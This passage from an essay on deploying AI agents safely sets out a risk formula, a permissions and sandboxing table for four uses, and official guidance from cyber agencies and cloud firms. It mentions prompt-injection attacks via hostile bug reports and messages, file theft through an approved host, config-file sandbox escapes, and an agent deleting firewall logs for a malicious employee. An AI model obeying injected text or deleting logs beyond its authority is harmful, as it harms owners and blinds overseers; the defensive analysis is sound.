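events per year = mistakes + hostile texts × chance that each one causes the loss

Suppose Dana's agent causes 0.01 events a year by mistake, so running it under her own account looks cheapest. Strangers then start sending it 100 hostile bug reports a year, each with a 1% chance of success. The rate rises to 1.01 events a year, and the sandbox becomes the cheapest design, even though the model is as reliable as before. With an attack as effective as the one wunderwuzzi built for Claude Code, two reports a year would be enough.

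The size of the reachable loss also affects how many people attack. Few would put much effort into an agent that can do £2,000 of damage, but one with access to a valuable customer database is worth studying for weeks. Broad permissions can therefore increase both numbers in the formula, and containment can reduce them, although some attackers won't know what an agent can reach until they try.

If an agent works only on material its owner wrote, strangers can't get text to it, and its rate of harmful actions may stay near the rate of ordinary mistakes. Once it can read a public issue tracker, a stranger can raise that rate by posting text there without the owner's permission, so a good record from before then is little guide to how the agent will behave afterwards.

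### Losses a company can't survive

Averages are also misleading when a single loss would be ruinous. At 0.01 events a year, the developer's account costs £500 a year less on average than the separate account. Among 1,000 companies that chose it, about 990 would save £5,000 each in friction in a typical year, and about ten would lose £500,000 each. If Dana's company has only £300,000 in reserve, such a loss would close it before later savings could make up the difference. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such event is nearly 10%. The separate account reduces the worst loss to £50,000, which the company could survive, so it is worth the extra £500 a year.

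Nor can the company easily find out whether its rate really is as low as 0.01. If events are independent and arrive at a steady rate r, the chance of seeing none in T years of running one agent is

e^(−rT)

If an agent causes a serious accident once a century on average, the probability of seeing no accidents falls to 5% only after about 300 agent-years. To be reasonably confident that the rate is lower than that, the company would need to run 300 agents for a year without a serious accident, all on the same model and under the same conditions. A developer who has run one agent for a year without an accident can't tell whether the rate is one a century or one every few years.

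*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the clearest official support for this kind of caution. It advises organisations to put resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency until security practices and testing mature. In the formula, reversibility lowers the reachable loss. For example, a tested backup that the agent can't delete allows data to be restored after a mistake or an attack, though it doesn't protect against a leak.

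### Four common uses

The table below gives a reasonable starting point for four uses of agents. The settings should be tighter where a loss would be ruinous and can be looser where mistakes are easy to undo.

| Use | Identity | Permissions | Containment | Acts needing approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages | No user login; a label for the agent in the company's own logs | Fetch pages; no private files or saved passwords | A fresh browser in a disposable sandbox, cut off from internal networks | Logging in, submitting forms, running downloads |
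| Editing code | The agent's own account, linked to the developer | Edit a copy of the project and propose changes; no production credentials | A sandbox with a short list of download sites | Accepting the change, contacting any other site |
| Answering a mailbox | A token that names both the user and the agent | Read one correspondence at a time and reply to the people already in it | A new session for each correspondence; no web access | Adding recipients or attachments, promising money, deleting mail |
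| Operating production systems | The agent's own account, with a named person responsible | Read status information; short-lived permission for one specific repair | A separate part of the network; no access to public text, and no power to change logs or backups | Deletions, resets, permission changes, new outside connections |

Reading public pages is the safest of these uses, but only if the agent has nothing worth stealing. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, warns that even fetching a page can trigger actions, such as confirming a request or starting a password reset. An agent without the user's cookies or login can do much less harm this way. The user's request may also contain private information, so Meta would tell the user how the agent might share it.

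For code, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also calls for blocking the agent from changing its own configuration files, even inside the project and even if the user approves. A list of folders can miss this restriction. The files can contain commands that the agent program later runs outside the sandbox, so an attacker who edits one may not need to break out of the sandbox. NVIDIA also calls for fresh approval for each exception to the sandbox's limits, because an attacker could later exploit a permission that the user granted for a good reason.

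A mailbox is the hardest case for the Rule of Two, because replying to strangers with useful information involves all three properties. Having a person check every reply would satisfy the rule, but in a busy mailbox people would soon stop reading carefully. Limiting each session to one correspondence avoids much of the problem, because an agent hijacked by a stranger's message can reveal only what is in that correspondence, which the stranger has probably already seen. A real drawback is that the agent can't look up an earlier discussion with someone else. The agent could also still hallucinate a promise of a refund, so promises of money need approval.

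In production, even a trusted person's instructions can be dangerous. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and has broad permission to write files. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the employee had no authority to ask. Denying the agent access to the logs prevents this, and the agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

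### What the official guidance supports

The cyber agencies and the cloud companies agree with much of the table. Like NIST, the six agencies behind the Australian-led guidance want each agent to be a distinct principal with its own keys. They also want credentials to expire when the job ends. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice in August 2026 after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC tells organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing its controls. It recommends a robust sandbox for higher-risk agents and counts every key and logged-in session as part of the blast radius.

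AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, advice for customers of Amazon's cloud service, explains how to set up such permissions. The program that runs the agent has a role with broad limits, and each task gets narrower, temporary credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. If the agent acts for a user, the service also checks that user's rights. A separate cap on the role's permissions holds even if somebody, or the agent itself, rewrites the role's policy. This setup would have made a forgotten token like the one at PocketOS much less dangerous, though expiry does little against an agent that misuses a credential while it is still valid.

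AWS also suggests deriving permissions from logs of what an agent has used. This is a good way to find unneeded permissions, but logs don't show whether an action was necessary or careless. If an agent has been choosing administrator tools when ordinary ones would do, a policy based on its logs would still allow it to use them.

The sources disagree most clearly about production systems. The six agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude the table's last row and many mailboxes. The AWS page sets no such limit and describes how to grant elevated permissions for the length of an operation. Meta goes further, since its hypothetical coding agent would change production systems with few human checks. AWS and Meta both gain from wider use of agents, but the agencies' position isn't entirely settled, because their guidance also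 includes approval rules for resetting systems and deleting critical records. Those rules would hardly be necessary if everyone followed the advice on low-risk tasks. For a company that could not survive losing its live data, the agencies' limit is the better default.

The six agencies list outgoing network traffic among the actions that may need a person's approval. But a coding agent connects to download sites so often that asking every time would lead to the careless approvals described earlier. The table instead follows NVIDIA's approach of approving a short list of sites in advance and asking only about others.

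Heaton describes four levels of network access from the NCSC's advice. At level 1 the agent can reach the whole internet, and at level 2 it can reach only approved destinations. Level 3 allows contact only with the service that runs the model, and at level 4 the model runs inside the sandbox with no outside access. An agent that reads arbitrary public pages needs something close to level 1, so it should hold no secrets. Code editing usually fits level 2, or a stricter level if the sandbox already contains everything the tests need.

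Heaton is right that read-only access isn't automatically safe, because the agent can still leak data. He says that a list of approved hosts closes that route. It closes most such routes, but the theft of files through Claude Cowork used an approved host, so the list also has to limit what the agent can do at each host. Anthropic writes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to production. That is sound advice for a company worried about deletion, but it helps little against disclosure if the agent can also read strangers' text and send messages.

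The six agencies recommend starting with small, low-risk deployments and gradually increasing an agent's access with experience. A trial of a few months works well for measuring friction and finding common mistakes. But it can't show that disasters happen less than once a century, so a clean trial is a weak reason to give an agent access to irreplaceable data. A better reason is having successfully restored that data, in a test, from a backup the agent can't reach.
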